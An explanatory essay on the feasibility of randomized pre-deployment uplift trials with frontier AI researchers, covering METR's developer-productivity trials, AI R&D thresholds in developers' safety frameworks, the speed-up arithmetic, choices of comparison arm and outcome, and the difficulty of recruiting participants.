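# The feasibility of pre-deployment uplift trials with frontier AI researchers

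## What an uplift trial is and why a developer would want one before release

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much an AI model changes what people achieve. The experimenters randomly choose which people, or which pieces of work, get the model and which go without it or get only an older model. The difference in results is the uplift. Researchers have run such trials in biosecurity, cybersecurity, education and the study of labour. A trial is harder to run when the participants are researchers at frontier AI developers (companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that build the most capable models) and it must finish before the company releases the model under test. Such a trial would aim to measure how much AI has begun to speed up AI development.

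The word "uplift" has no settled meaning in the field. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several uses. The research organisation RAND uses it for any rise in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute used it for the help that AI gives to people who want to do harm, and OpenAI has used it for differences between one model version and the next. RAND's broad sense fits research work best. The word suggests a gain, but a trial can also find no effect or a loss, and the best-known trial of AI in software work found a loss.

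### What random assignment does

Suppose a company finds in its records that researchers who use a new model every day finish 40% more experiments than colleagues who rarely use it. The model may have caused the gap, but the daily users may also have been faster workers all along, had projects better suited to AI, or been on teams with more computing power. Statisticians call this a selection effect, meaning that the two groups already differed before anyone used the model. Comparing each person's AI-assisted and unassisted tasks doesn't remove the problem, because people give the model the tasks they expect it to do well.

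Assigning access to the model at random spreads talent, enthusiasm and convenient projects roughly equally across two groups, along with differences nobody thought to record. The group that works without the model, or with an older one, is the comparison arm. The difference in results between the groups then reflects the effect of access to the model, plus some luck. A confidence interval expresses that luck as the range of effect sizes that fit the data, by convention at the 95% level. The interval narrows as the number of people and tasks grows.

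The experimenters can randomize by person or by task. If they randomize by task, every participant works under both conditions, so a fast worker speeds up both and the differences between people largely cancel out.

### METR's trial of the tools of early 2025

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a task-by-task trial between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 programmers who maintain large, public software projects and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their project for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

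Each developer listed real work their project needed, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each item would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that item. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none; most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens, reported their hours, and submitted the finished code to the project's usual review. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden, which took about two hours each.

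Earlier field studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, and found 14% to 51% more output with AI. But a developer with an AI tool may write longer code for the same function, or split one job into three submissions, which raises the count without getting more work done. METR avoided this problem by fixing the tasks before the coin flip and measuring how long each one took.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. This is a speed-up factor of about 0.84x. The factor is the time needed in the comparison arm divided by the time needed with the tested model, so 2x would mean half the time. The raw averages differed by more, 34%, because the tasks randomly assigned to the AI arm happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' own forecasts, made before the random assignment.

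The developers believed the opposite. They expected beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after months of working with and without it, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, a speed-up factor of 1.25x. Outside forecasters were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. The developers could tell long jobs from short ones, as their forecasts tracked the real durations fairly well (correlations of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they misjudged AI's effect on their speed both before and after using it.

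The trial had only sixteen participants and the interval comes close to zero, so the size of the slowdown is imprecisely estimated. The evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect is much stronger, because the 20% saving they believed in lies far outside the interval. Developers reported their own hours, though screen recordings provided a check, and in 54 recordings Becker and colleagues found three cases of forbidden AI use. They also found that developers didn't use AI in about 16% of the recorded tasks that permitted it, so the trial measured the effect of being allowed to use AI, which is slightly weaker than the effect of using it.

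Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found support for five. The developers were over-optimistic about AI, they knew their own code too well to need much help, and the projects were large and old. The tools were also unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions) and lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-time maintainers have. Several of these explanations would not apply to a small new project or to unfamiliar code, where the same tools may well have saved time.

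The result no longer describes current AI, because it concerns the tools of early 2025 and much more capable models have since overtaken them. METR called it a snapshot in a statement quoted in *Study on AI Coding Tools* (2025), and planned to keep using the method to estimate how much AI speeds up AI research. By February 2026, after a second trial in late 2025, METR (2026) was describing newer data in terms of how AI accelerates developers. The result is still a warning against relying on developers' beliefs about how AI affects their work. Sixteen experts with direct daily experience were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, and only random assignment would have shown them the error.

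### The decision that waits for the answer

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that name capability thresholds, which are levels of ability or acceleration at which they would introduce stronger safeguards. These frameworks include separate thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that it has one because faster AI research could by itself make every other danger the policy covers, such as help with biological weapons, arrive very quickly.

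The wording below comes from Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Developer and threshold | What has to be true | Whose achievement it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | The model alone |
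| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at twice the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research | The company |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | The researcher with the model |
| OpenAI, Critical (early sign) | A superhuman research-scientist agent exists | The model alone |
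| OpenAI, Critical (late sign) | The company achieves a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months | The company |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost | The model alone |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | The company |

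Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. These classifications have already affected a release in another field, cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in September 2026 the company placed its model Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had put at that level, and tied the release to stronger protections. The wording of these thresholds may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

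Anthropic's plans for its own threshold include ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI-development activity that AI searches for threats, and systematic tests of how its models behave. Anthropic also promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last as long as Anthropic needs to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. A company in that position would clearly find a good measurement useful, but it would also be tempted to accept a bad one.

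The release date matters because Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly greater research-automation risks, it has 30 days from that conclusion to publish an analysis. The internal deadline is arguably more important, because a model that speeds up research does so from the day the company's own staff start using it, which can be well before any customer sees it. Some of the effect may therefore have already happened by the time the release analysis is due.

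A trial would be far more informative about some of these thresholds than others. It would give at most indirect evidence of whether a model could replace Anthropic's whole research staff, because that threshold concerns a model working by itself and the trial tests humans working with one. The same applies to OpenAI's threshold of a superhuman research scientist, which is also poorly defined. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing such an agent from a model that is superhuman at narrow tasks, and that self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluator.

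OpenAI's High threshold, by contrast, comes close to describing an uplift trial, in which a developer gives researchers the model and measures whether they gain as much from it as they would from a capable human assistant.

The company-wide thresholds fall in between. To meet Anthropic's, the pace of progress must double, and Anthropic must find it plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. A curve of benchmark scores cannot identify the cause, because it would look the same if the company had bought twice as many chips. A randomized trial could help to do so, though it would measure only the effect on people's work. That effect matters because a company can be moving much faster long before its models can replace anyone. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk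 report, complained that the company's argument had overlooked that possibility. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in November Anthropic determined that it had met the acceleration threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

### From one task to the pace of AI progress

"Twice the rate of progress" refers to progress in AI capabilities as a whole, not to the productivity of researchers. Anthropic (2026) revised its wording in April to make this clear, because enough readers had thought the earlier version might mean that researchers work twice as fast. The two can differ widely, as an invented example shows.

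A research group has a project that takes 100 hours, half spent writing code and half spent choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. A new model cuts a ten-hour coding task to two hours, a 5x speed-up. If all the coding speeds up equally and nothing else changes, the project now takes 60 hours, so the group gets about 1.67x as much done. This gain in the whole group's output is called team uplift. Even if coding took no time, the other 50 hours would remain, so the group could not exceed 2x. Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled this kind of bottleneck, with the caveat that some of his colleagues dispute his assumptions. The group could raise the limit by reorganising, for example by letting the model interpret results too, or by switching to projects that need a lot of code and little waiting. Those changes count towards team uplift, but timing a single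 coding task would not measure them.

Acceleration, the rise in the pace of AI progress itself, is smaller than the gain in researchers' productivity. Anthropic illustrates its threshold with a baseline year in which training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Researchers can speed up only the algorithms, and they need compute to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter about equally, so that the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. If every group in the company gained 1.67x, algorithms would improve about 1.29 times as fast. Compute would grow as before, so overall progress would be roughly 15% faster, compared with the 5x gain on the coding task.

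The same arithmetic shows how much more labour it would take to reach the threshold. Doubling the baseline pace means an 81-fold gain in a year. Compute still supplies a factor of three, so algorithms must supply the other 27, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one. Under the square-root rule, that takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is 4x to 9x, and perhaps 10x after some months of acceleration, because researchers find the easy ideas first and each new one takes more work. These are rough figures from a deliberately crude model, and a single brilliant suggestion from an AI could upset them, since it might double training efficiency without saving anyone any working time. Still, they give an idea of what a trial would have to find. If a trial showed Anthropic's researchers getting through their work three times as fast, that would be a remarkable result for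 the model, but by this arithmetic the company's overall progress would have sped up by only about 1.4x.

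## Deciding what to compare and what to count as a gain

Before a trial can produce a figure like that threefold gain, the experimenters have to decide what to compare the new model with, what to assign at random, and what to count as getting more done. These choices can change the result substantially. In one example below, the same tool speeds up the same engineer by 1.67x or 3x, depending only on which tasks are counted.

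### No AI or the previous model

Developers define their thresholds relative to a past period. OpenAI compares its researchers with their 2024 baseline, and in February 2026 Anthropic described its threshold as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Such thresholds cover AI's whole effect, including what earlier models already contributed, so researchers in the comparison arm have to work without AI.

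A release decision depends on a smaller quantity, which is the change when this model replaces the one people already use. Google takes this approach to new versions of a model in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). It checks whether the new version is materially more capable than the last one it fully assessed, and whether the difference could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It uses benchmarks and similar tests. The equivalent in a trial would be to give the comparison arm the previous model.

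Comparing the new model with no AI can't replace comparing it with the previous model, or the reverse. If researchers work 2.5 times as fast with the new model as with no AI, but already worked 2.4 times as fast with the old one, the release changes very little. If four releases in a row each make researchers 1.2 times as fast as the release before, they end up 2.07 times as fast, though none of the four trials would have looked alarming. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who run uplift trials, one of whom called this the "boiling frog" problem. A company could multiply the results of successive trials to estimate the total speedup, but only if the tasks and participants stayed comparable, and the uncertainty would grow with every step.

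"No AI" is also hard to define. Another interviewee pointed out that a control group always has some technology, and that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants. In OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, the baseline is the tools available in 2021. Its self-improvement threshold specifies 2024 but no tools, and by then researchers already had chatbots that could write code. The closest match would be a comparison arm that uses 2024 models, which a developer could presumably restore from its archive. A strict ban on AI would probably exaggerate the gain, because it would remove help that people had in 2024, and because researchers who have delegated their coding for two years may have become slower at doing it by hand.

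The previous model is a more convenient comparison arm than no AI. Both groups can use the same interface, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends, and the experimenters can try to hide which model is behind it. People who know they have the better tool may work differently, and in a trial of AI against no AI, participants can't be kept from knowing which they have. Regular users might still recognise the new model by its answers. METR has piloted a trial of one model against another. The expected difference between two models is smaller, though, so it takes more data to detect. With enough participants, a company could run all three arms and compare the new model with both the previous model and no AI.

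### Tasks, people or whole teams

In its 2025 trial, METR decided at random whether AI was allowed on each task. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a small trial of work closer to research. Five people tried to reproduce the findings of 20 papers from machine learning and the social sciences, sometimes with AI agents (programs that carry out many steps by themselves) and sometimes alone. The experimenters assigned the papers at random, randomised their order so that practice would not favour either condition, and stopped each attempt after three hours.

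Comparing AI-allowed tasks with AI-forbidden ones works best when each task has a clear start and end and only one person works on it. It works badly when people run several agents at the same time, as METR found many developers were doing by February 2026. If an agent works on an AI-allowed task while the researcher does a forbidden one by hand, the same hour counts toward both tasks. The trial also misses changes that happen between tasks, such as a decision to test six ideas instead of two because coding now takes less effort.

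Assigning people to a condition for several weeks gives them time to reorganise their work around the model, but colleagues in different conditions can share methods and materials. *Principles and Guidelines* gives the example of an employee with AI who passes AI-generated templates to teammates without it. This improves the comparison arm's results and shrinks the measured effect. Sharing also makes the confidence interval misleadingly narrow, because ten teammates who share their methods provide less information than ten strangers. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommends randomising at the level where the sharing happens, which in a research group is usually the team.

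Randomizing whole teams is the only one of these designs that measures team uplift directly. But each team counts as roughly one observation, and a company with 200 researchers in groups of ten has only 20 teams. Teams may also share a pool of chips. If the teams with the new model launch more experiments, the others wait longer for theirs. The difference between the two groups then overstates the gain, because the company as a whole has no more computing power than before.

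A staggered launch could let a developer run such a trial with little extra effort. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues observed that companies often introduce new technology in phases anyway. If the developer chose at random which teams got the new model first, the teams still waiting would serve as a comparison group for a few weeks. Those teams would still have the previous model, so the trial would help answer the release question but not the threshold question.

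There is very little evidence on what AI does for whole research groups, and the best-known study has been discredited. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, posted a paper about an American company with over 1,000 researchers, which had supposedly randomized its scientists' access to an AI tool for discovering materials. The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* reports that the paper credited the tool with 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT said it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper acknowledges in a footnote, said its findings should not be relied on.

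The remaining evidence comes from other kinds of teams. *Pairit* (2026), which presents a software platform for live experiments, reports an experiment in which 2,234 online participants produced advertising campaigns in pairs, some with a human partner and some with an AI. The AI replaced a teammate in that experiment, whereas a research group would add it to an existing team. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) cites a large exercise that compared human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams. That exercise is closer to research, but the teams were replicating existing studies, so other people had already chosen the questions. If the materials study is excluded, there seems to be no published randomized trial of AI across established research groups, let alone at a frontier developer.

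### Time, quality or value

Time is the easiest outcome to measure, provided that the experimenters fix the tasks in advance and the finished work is equally good in both arms. But the quality may well differ. Some developers in METR's second trial reported that AI changed the quality of what they produced for a given task (METR, 2026). Kwa (2026) examined the ten developers in METR's first trial who had completed tasks both with and without access to AI, and found that they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code when they could use it. Longer code for the same function can take more time to maintain, and the trial didn't measure that time.

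Graders can score the quality of a piece of work if they don't know which arm it came from. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that experimenters strip identifying details, shuffle the outputs and check that the graders agree. This is feasible for a bug fix, but it may take months to learn whether a research idea was good.

Developers most want to know the value of the work, which is also the hardest outcome to pin down. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) defined value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", to distinguish it from speed. Another METR note (2026), on task substitution, shows how much the two can differ.

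Its example is an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a code change. The old day's work now takes six hours, a speed-up of 1.33x. But the engineer still works eight hours and now produces four documents and eight code changes, which would have taken 12 hours without AI, a speed-up of 1.5x. The gain in value lies between the two. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 1.41x. When AI makes code changes five times as fast, the speed-up is 1.67x for the old day's work and 3x for the new day's work, and the gain in value is 2.24x.

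The lowest figure leaves out the benefit of shifting effort towards tasks that now take less time. The highest counts in full work that nobody would have thought worth doing by hand. METR shows that value must lie between the two if people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps them. METR's first trial gives reason to doubt that people know this.

The choice of task list therefore determines much of the result. A list from 2024 will tend to underestimate uplift, and a list that researchers draw up today, with AI in mind, will tend to overestimate it. A trial could sample from both lists and report the two results as rough bounds. The most workable main outcome is probably the time it takes to finish a task to a standard that the experimenters set beforehand, because measuring it doesn't require judging what the result is worth.

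### From the speed-up of a task to the speed-up of a project

A trial that times tasks gives a speed-up factor for one kind of work; call it *s*. Suppose a whole project takes *T* hours without AI, and a share *p* of those hours goes to the work that AI speeds up. That part now takes *pT*/*s* hours, and the rest still takes (1 − *p*)*T*. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

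If coding takes up 40% of a project (*p* = 0.4) and becomes five times as fast (*s* = 5), the project takes 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 of its original time, so it goes about 1.47 times as fast. As *s* grows, the overall speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*), which is 1.67x in this case. To reach 2x, the part that AI leaves untouched must take less than half of the original time, so *p* must exceed one half however large *s* is. With a fivefold speed-up in coding, *p* must be at least 62.5%.

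| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That work goes 2x as fast | 5x | 20x | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11x | 1.19x | 1.23x | 1.25x |
| 40% | 1.25x | 1.47x | 1.61x | 1.67x |
| 60% | 1.43x | 1.92x | 2.33x | 2.50x |
| 80% | 1.67x | 2.78x | 4.17x | 5.00x |

Extending a fivefold speed-up from 40% of the work to 60% helps more than making the original 40% instantaneous. So if a trial measures the speed-up, *s*, precisely but the company guesses at the share of work it applies to, *p*, the larger uncertainty may remain.

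*p* has to be the share of time before AI arrived, and it is easy to use today's share by mistake. In the 40% example, coding with AI takes only 8 of the remaining 68 hours, or 12%. A company that asked its researchers how they spend their time today and put 12% into the formula would get about 1.1x instead of the true 1.47x.

The formula's ceiling holds only if the tasks and their proportions stay the same. METR's engineer with the fivefold speed-up spends half the day on code, so the formula caps the gain at 2x. Yet the value of the engineer's work rises 2.24x, because the engineer produces much more code now that it takes less time.

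Limited computing power, however, can make the gain smaller than the formula predicts. The formula holds the remaining hours constant, but researchers who write code faster will submit more experiments, and unless the company adds chips, everyone will wait longer for results. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research and development is proportional to labour raised to the power of 0.55. By this rule, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times the researcher output. In Cotra's model, the figure was as high as nine times.

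The formula also adds up hours as if only one task happened at a time. In the 40% example, if an agent does its 8 hours of coding while the researcher does the other 60 hours of work, the project takes 60 hours instead of 68. Someone who supervises agents on several projects could gain more than this, or could lose the gain to checking the agents' work and switching between projects.

Tasks that nobody would have tried without AI don't appear in the formula. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for those that add little value and that people do only because AI has made them easy. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Suppose such a job would take 40 hours by hand, takes one hour with AI, and is worth two hours of ordinary work. The speed-up in time is 40x, but the researcher gains only the equivalent of one extra hour of ordinary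 work. Other newly possible tasks are worth far more. An experiment that used to be too laborious to attempt might turn out to be the most important one of the year, and a trial restricted to tasks people already did without AI would miss it.

### Where the usual assumptions fail

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed people about 16 studies with a median of 110 participants. Biology was the most common subject. They sorted the difficulties interviewees described into nine groups. The only one they judged to be specific to language models was that the treatment can change during the trial without anyone being told. One interviewee described a model that had begun to refuse requests it used to accept, with no way to get the earlier version back. A developer testing its own model should be able to avoid this more easily, because it can freeze the version. Freezing may still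 be awkward shortly before release, when engineers want to keep correcting the model.

Four other difficulties also occur in ordinary trials, but the standard remedies are inadequate for AI. They are the choice of comparison arm, differences in how well people use AI, participants' expectations, and leakage between the arms. On leakage, an interviewee said that control patients in a drug trial probably can't get the drug, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. Practitioners suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites, and a final amnesty that lets participants admit to cheating without penalty so that analysts can exclude the affected data.

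They also stressed that results go out of date quickly. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on the next model overnight, but a new trial needs new participants. It is less clear how these problems affect trials inside a frontier developer, because only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists 33 requirements that address many of the same concerns. Experimenters should justify their comparison arm, name one main outcome, and register the analysis plan before they collect data. They should fix the model version and use logs to check who actually used AI. The main analysis should compare people by the condition they were assigned, even if they ignored it, because people who ignore their assignment are unlikely to be typical. No one has yet tested whether trials that follow these rules turn out better.

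The guidelines also set a standard of evidence for new claims, a p-value below 0.005. This means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme in fewer than one in 200 trials, compared with the usual limit of one in 20. METR's 2025 trial would have missed this standard, since its confidence interval implies a p-value of roughly 0.03.

Such a standard protects against announcing an effect that doesn't exist. But for a company deciding whether it needs stronger safeguards, missing a real effect is the greater risk. If its trial gave a confidence interval from 0.9x to 2.6x, the result would not count as significant, yet researchers might be working more than twice as fast. The guidelines mention equivalence testing, which suits this case better because it reverses the burden of proof. To conclude that a model's effect is small, the company would have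 to show that the whole interval lies below the smallest gain that would matter.

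## Recruiting researchers who will accept the comparison arm

A company needs a narrow confidence interval to show that a model's effect is small. That takes a lot of research work, and if the trial compares the model with no AI, researchers must do about half of that work without AI. Those who have used AI every day for two years may not agree to this. In METR's second trial of AI in software work, so many developers avoided the comparison arm that METR stopped trusting the result.

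### Who could take part

A developer's own researchers would make the most realistic participants. They do the work that the thresholds describe, on the company's code and chips, and many may already use unreleased models. But there are few of them, and nobody seems to have published a reliable count. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of researchers at frontier companies among the figures that someone still has to compile. The paper also treats a falling headcount as a sign of automation, so the pool may shrink as the measurement becomes more important.

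Only some of these researchers would volunteer. Paskov and colleagues asked 53 experts on uplift trials for an hour-long interview, and 16 agreed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a trial about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for which over 7,000 people were invited and just over 2,000 registered. Both rates are around 30%, which would give a company with 300 suitable researchers about 90 volunteers. Some of those would drop out when they learned that they had to work without AI. Answering a questionnaire takes far less effort, yet METR's survey in early 2026 reached only 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students.

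Using staff also takes up research time. Kwa estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Suppose AI makes researchers twice as fast, and a trial forbids it on a random half of their tasks. Work that would have taken 100 hours with AI now takes 150. If AI makes them five times as fast, the same work takes 300 hours. The larger the speedup, the more time the trial takes, and managers would have to approve this in the busy weeks before a release. If the comparison arm used the previous model instead, and the new model made researchers 1.2 times as fast as the previous one, the work would take only 110 hours.

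Staff have a conflict of interest too. They know whether they are using AI on a task, they can guess which result would delay the release, and many own shares in the company. The company may dislike either result. Chan and colleagues note that if people working with AI did much better than AI alone, it could undermine the marketing of AI agents, while better results from AI alone could alarm the public about unemployment or loss of control. An outside evaluator could run the trial under a contract that guarantees the right to publish, but one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees found that such terms depend on which side has more bargaining power.

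Researchers at rival firms have the right skills, but a company is very unlikely to show a competitor its unreleased model and training code. People who have recently left such firms are easier to hire. For *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI models plan experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 human experts for comparison, all of whom had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. The experts earned $119 an hour and worked a median of 67 hours, and each attempt cost $9,123 on average, including computing. They accepted a ban on using AI to design experiments or interpret the results, but an AI agent wrote all their code, which is probably the work they would have least liked to do by hand.

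Academics are more numerous than company researchers and probably cheaper. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports paying people with a PhD, or working on one, £150 per task, plus £125 bonuses after the fifth and eighth tasks, for a total of £1,450 for eight tasks. Preference went to people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. Participants ranked AI agents' attempts to reproduce a published result, which is much less work than doing the research. Academics usually have less computing power than company researchers and don't know the company's internal tools. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees made a similar compromise, studying law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

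Secrecy doesn't completely rule out recruiting outsiders. The weapons trial used a model before its release and yielded 527 usable teams, but it was designed for people without expert knowledge, who could be found through universities and social media. A contractor or academic could similarly use an unreleased model after signing a confidentiality agreement, but would probably have to work on substitute tasks because the company's real projects are more sensitive than access to the model.

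### METR's second trial

In August 2025, METR began a larger version of its earlier trial, using the same procedure (METR, 2026). The 57 open-source developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Some of the new recruits worked on smaller and newer projects than the first group had. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

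The ten returning developers took 18% less time on tasks when AI was allowed (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), a speed-up factor of about 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x). The new recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more), a factor of 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x). Both estimates are more favorable to AI than the 19% slowdown of early 2025, but both intervals include no effect.

The smaller gain among the new recruits is a little surprising, since METR's first trial suggested that AI would help more on small, new projects. The two intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the difference. The lower pay may also have put off different kinds of people in the two groups.

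METR worried most about the developers and tasks missing from its data. More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, although METR was paying them to work on tasks of their own choice. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers submitted tasks but left them unfinished when METR forbade AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it.

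In each case the trial probably lost people or tasks for which AI would have helped more than average, so METR considers its estimates a probable lower bound. METR thinks the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. But the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI, who most resemble researchers at a frontier company. METR attributes most of the reluctance to higher expectations of AI and some of it to the pay cut. Because both changed between the two trials, the results can't show how much each contributed.

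Other errors could have made AI look better than it was. Developers who resent working by hand may do it half-heartedly, and others may be out of practice. *Cyborg evals* compares today's engineers to steel made since the first atomic tests, which is slightly radioactive and therefore useless for some instruments. It gives the example of a task that took an engineer eight hours in 2024 and now takes 20 without AI. If the same task takes four hours with AI, the speed-up is 5x relative to today's unaided engineer but only 2x relative to the engineer of 2024. Finding engineers who have never used AI would not help much, because they are few and probably atypical. Developers who ran several agents at once timed their work unreliably, which could have shifted the estimate in either direction. Still, the missing tasks look like the largest error, because some of them involved very large time savings.

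### How missing tasks shrink the measured gain

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Out of every ten tasks a group of researchers has, eight are ordinary and take five hours each by hand or four with AI. The other two, like the work that METR's developer avoided submitting, suit AI very well and take 20 hours each by hand or two with AI. AI cuts the total for all ten from 80 hours to 36, a speed-up of 2.22x.

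| What researchers do with the tasks that suit AI best | Average time per task without AI | Average time per task with AI | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit them and finish them in both arms | 8 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.22x |
| Submit them, but give up if they may not use AI | 5 hours | 3.6 hours | 1.39x |
| Never submit them | 5 hours | 4 hours | 1.25x |

If the researchers withhold two tasks in ten, most of the measured gain disappears. A larger sample would not help, because it would only narrow the interval around 1.25x. Random assignment can't correct the error either, because it balances only the tasks that enter the trial. If researchers give up on tasks after assignment, the arms also become unbalanced, because the hardest tasks remain in one arm and disappear from the other.

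TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's public data to estimate roughly how much of the speed-up the trial had missed. The speed-up was 6% over the whole sample. It was 12% on tasks that developers had expected, before the assignment, to take at least an hour less with AI, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most had a speed-up of 25%. When TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data, the overall figure rose to about 20%.

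TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference, and warns that no calculation can truly correct for data that nobody collected. The true figure could be higher than 20%, because that estimate assumes the missing tasks resemble those developers were willing to submit. A missing task that fell from 20 hours to two would save 90% of the time. METR's data are compatible with either a modest or a large speed-up, and further analysis of them is unlikely to settle which is right.

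### Ways to keep people in the trial

One of the design changes METR has proposed is to run shorter, more intensive sessions, possibly at higher pay. A researcher who would refuse to give up AI for a month might agree to two days, which would also be easier to supervise. But short sessions leave out slow experiments and don't give researchers time to reorganise their work around the model. Higher pay would probably bring back some of the open-source developers who left when the rate fell to $50. It would do less to attract a frontier company's own staff, who already earn a salary and may care more about their project falling behind.

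Participants in the comparison arm who are paid a fixed fee per task, or a bonus for good results, can earn more by secretly using AI. Paskov and colleagues call this a basic trade-off, because the incentives that make people try as hard as they would at work also give them a reason to cheat. Hourly pay reduces the temptation but gives participants in either arm little reason to hurry.

Giving everyone a fixed list of tasks prevents participants from withholding the ones that suit AI best. *TasteVal* shows that experienced researchers will work through set problems for dozens of hours if someone pays them. They can still decline to join, or give up when they learn that they can't use AI. The experimenters also now choose the tasks, so if they leave out the two in ten that suit AI best, they will measure 1.25x, just as if participants had withheld them. The tasks will also be unfamiliar, so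 the trial could overstate the gain. In METR's first trial, AI had little to add because developers knew their own code so well.

METR also considers randomising people rather than tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Participants then have no reason to hold back a particular task because of how it might be assigned. But METR expects this design to make the selection of participants worse, and it needs more people to detect the same effect. Someone who accepts a coin flip for each task may well refuse an even chance of spending the whole trial without AI. If the most enthusiastic users join and then quit when assigned to work without AI, mainly the people who needed it least will remain in the comparison arm. Comparing people by their assigned condition doesn't fix this, because those who quit leave no results to compare.

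A staggered launch, in which teams get the new model in random order, would avoid much of the recruitment problem, as Paskov and colleagues note, because it automatically includes the people whose work matters. Hardly anyone would refuse to keep the previous model for a few more weeks. *Cyborg evals* also recommends comparing people who have the current generation of AI with people who have the next, and expects this to be relatively easy and cheap. This is the most promising remedy for the recruitment problem. To measure the full effect of AI, though, a company still needs some people to work without it or with models from 2024. The most likely volunteers are a small number of well-paid former lab researchers working on fixed tasks for a few days.

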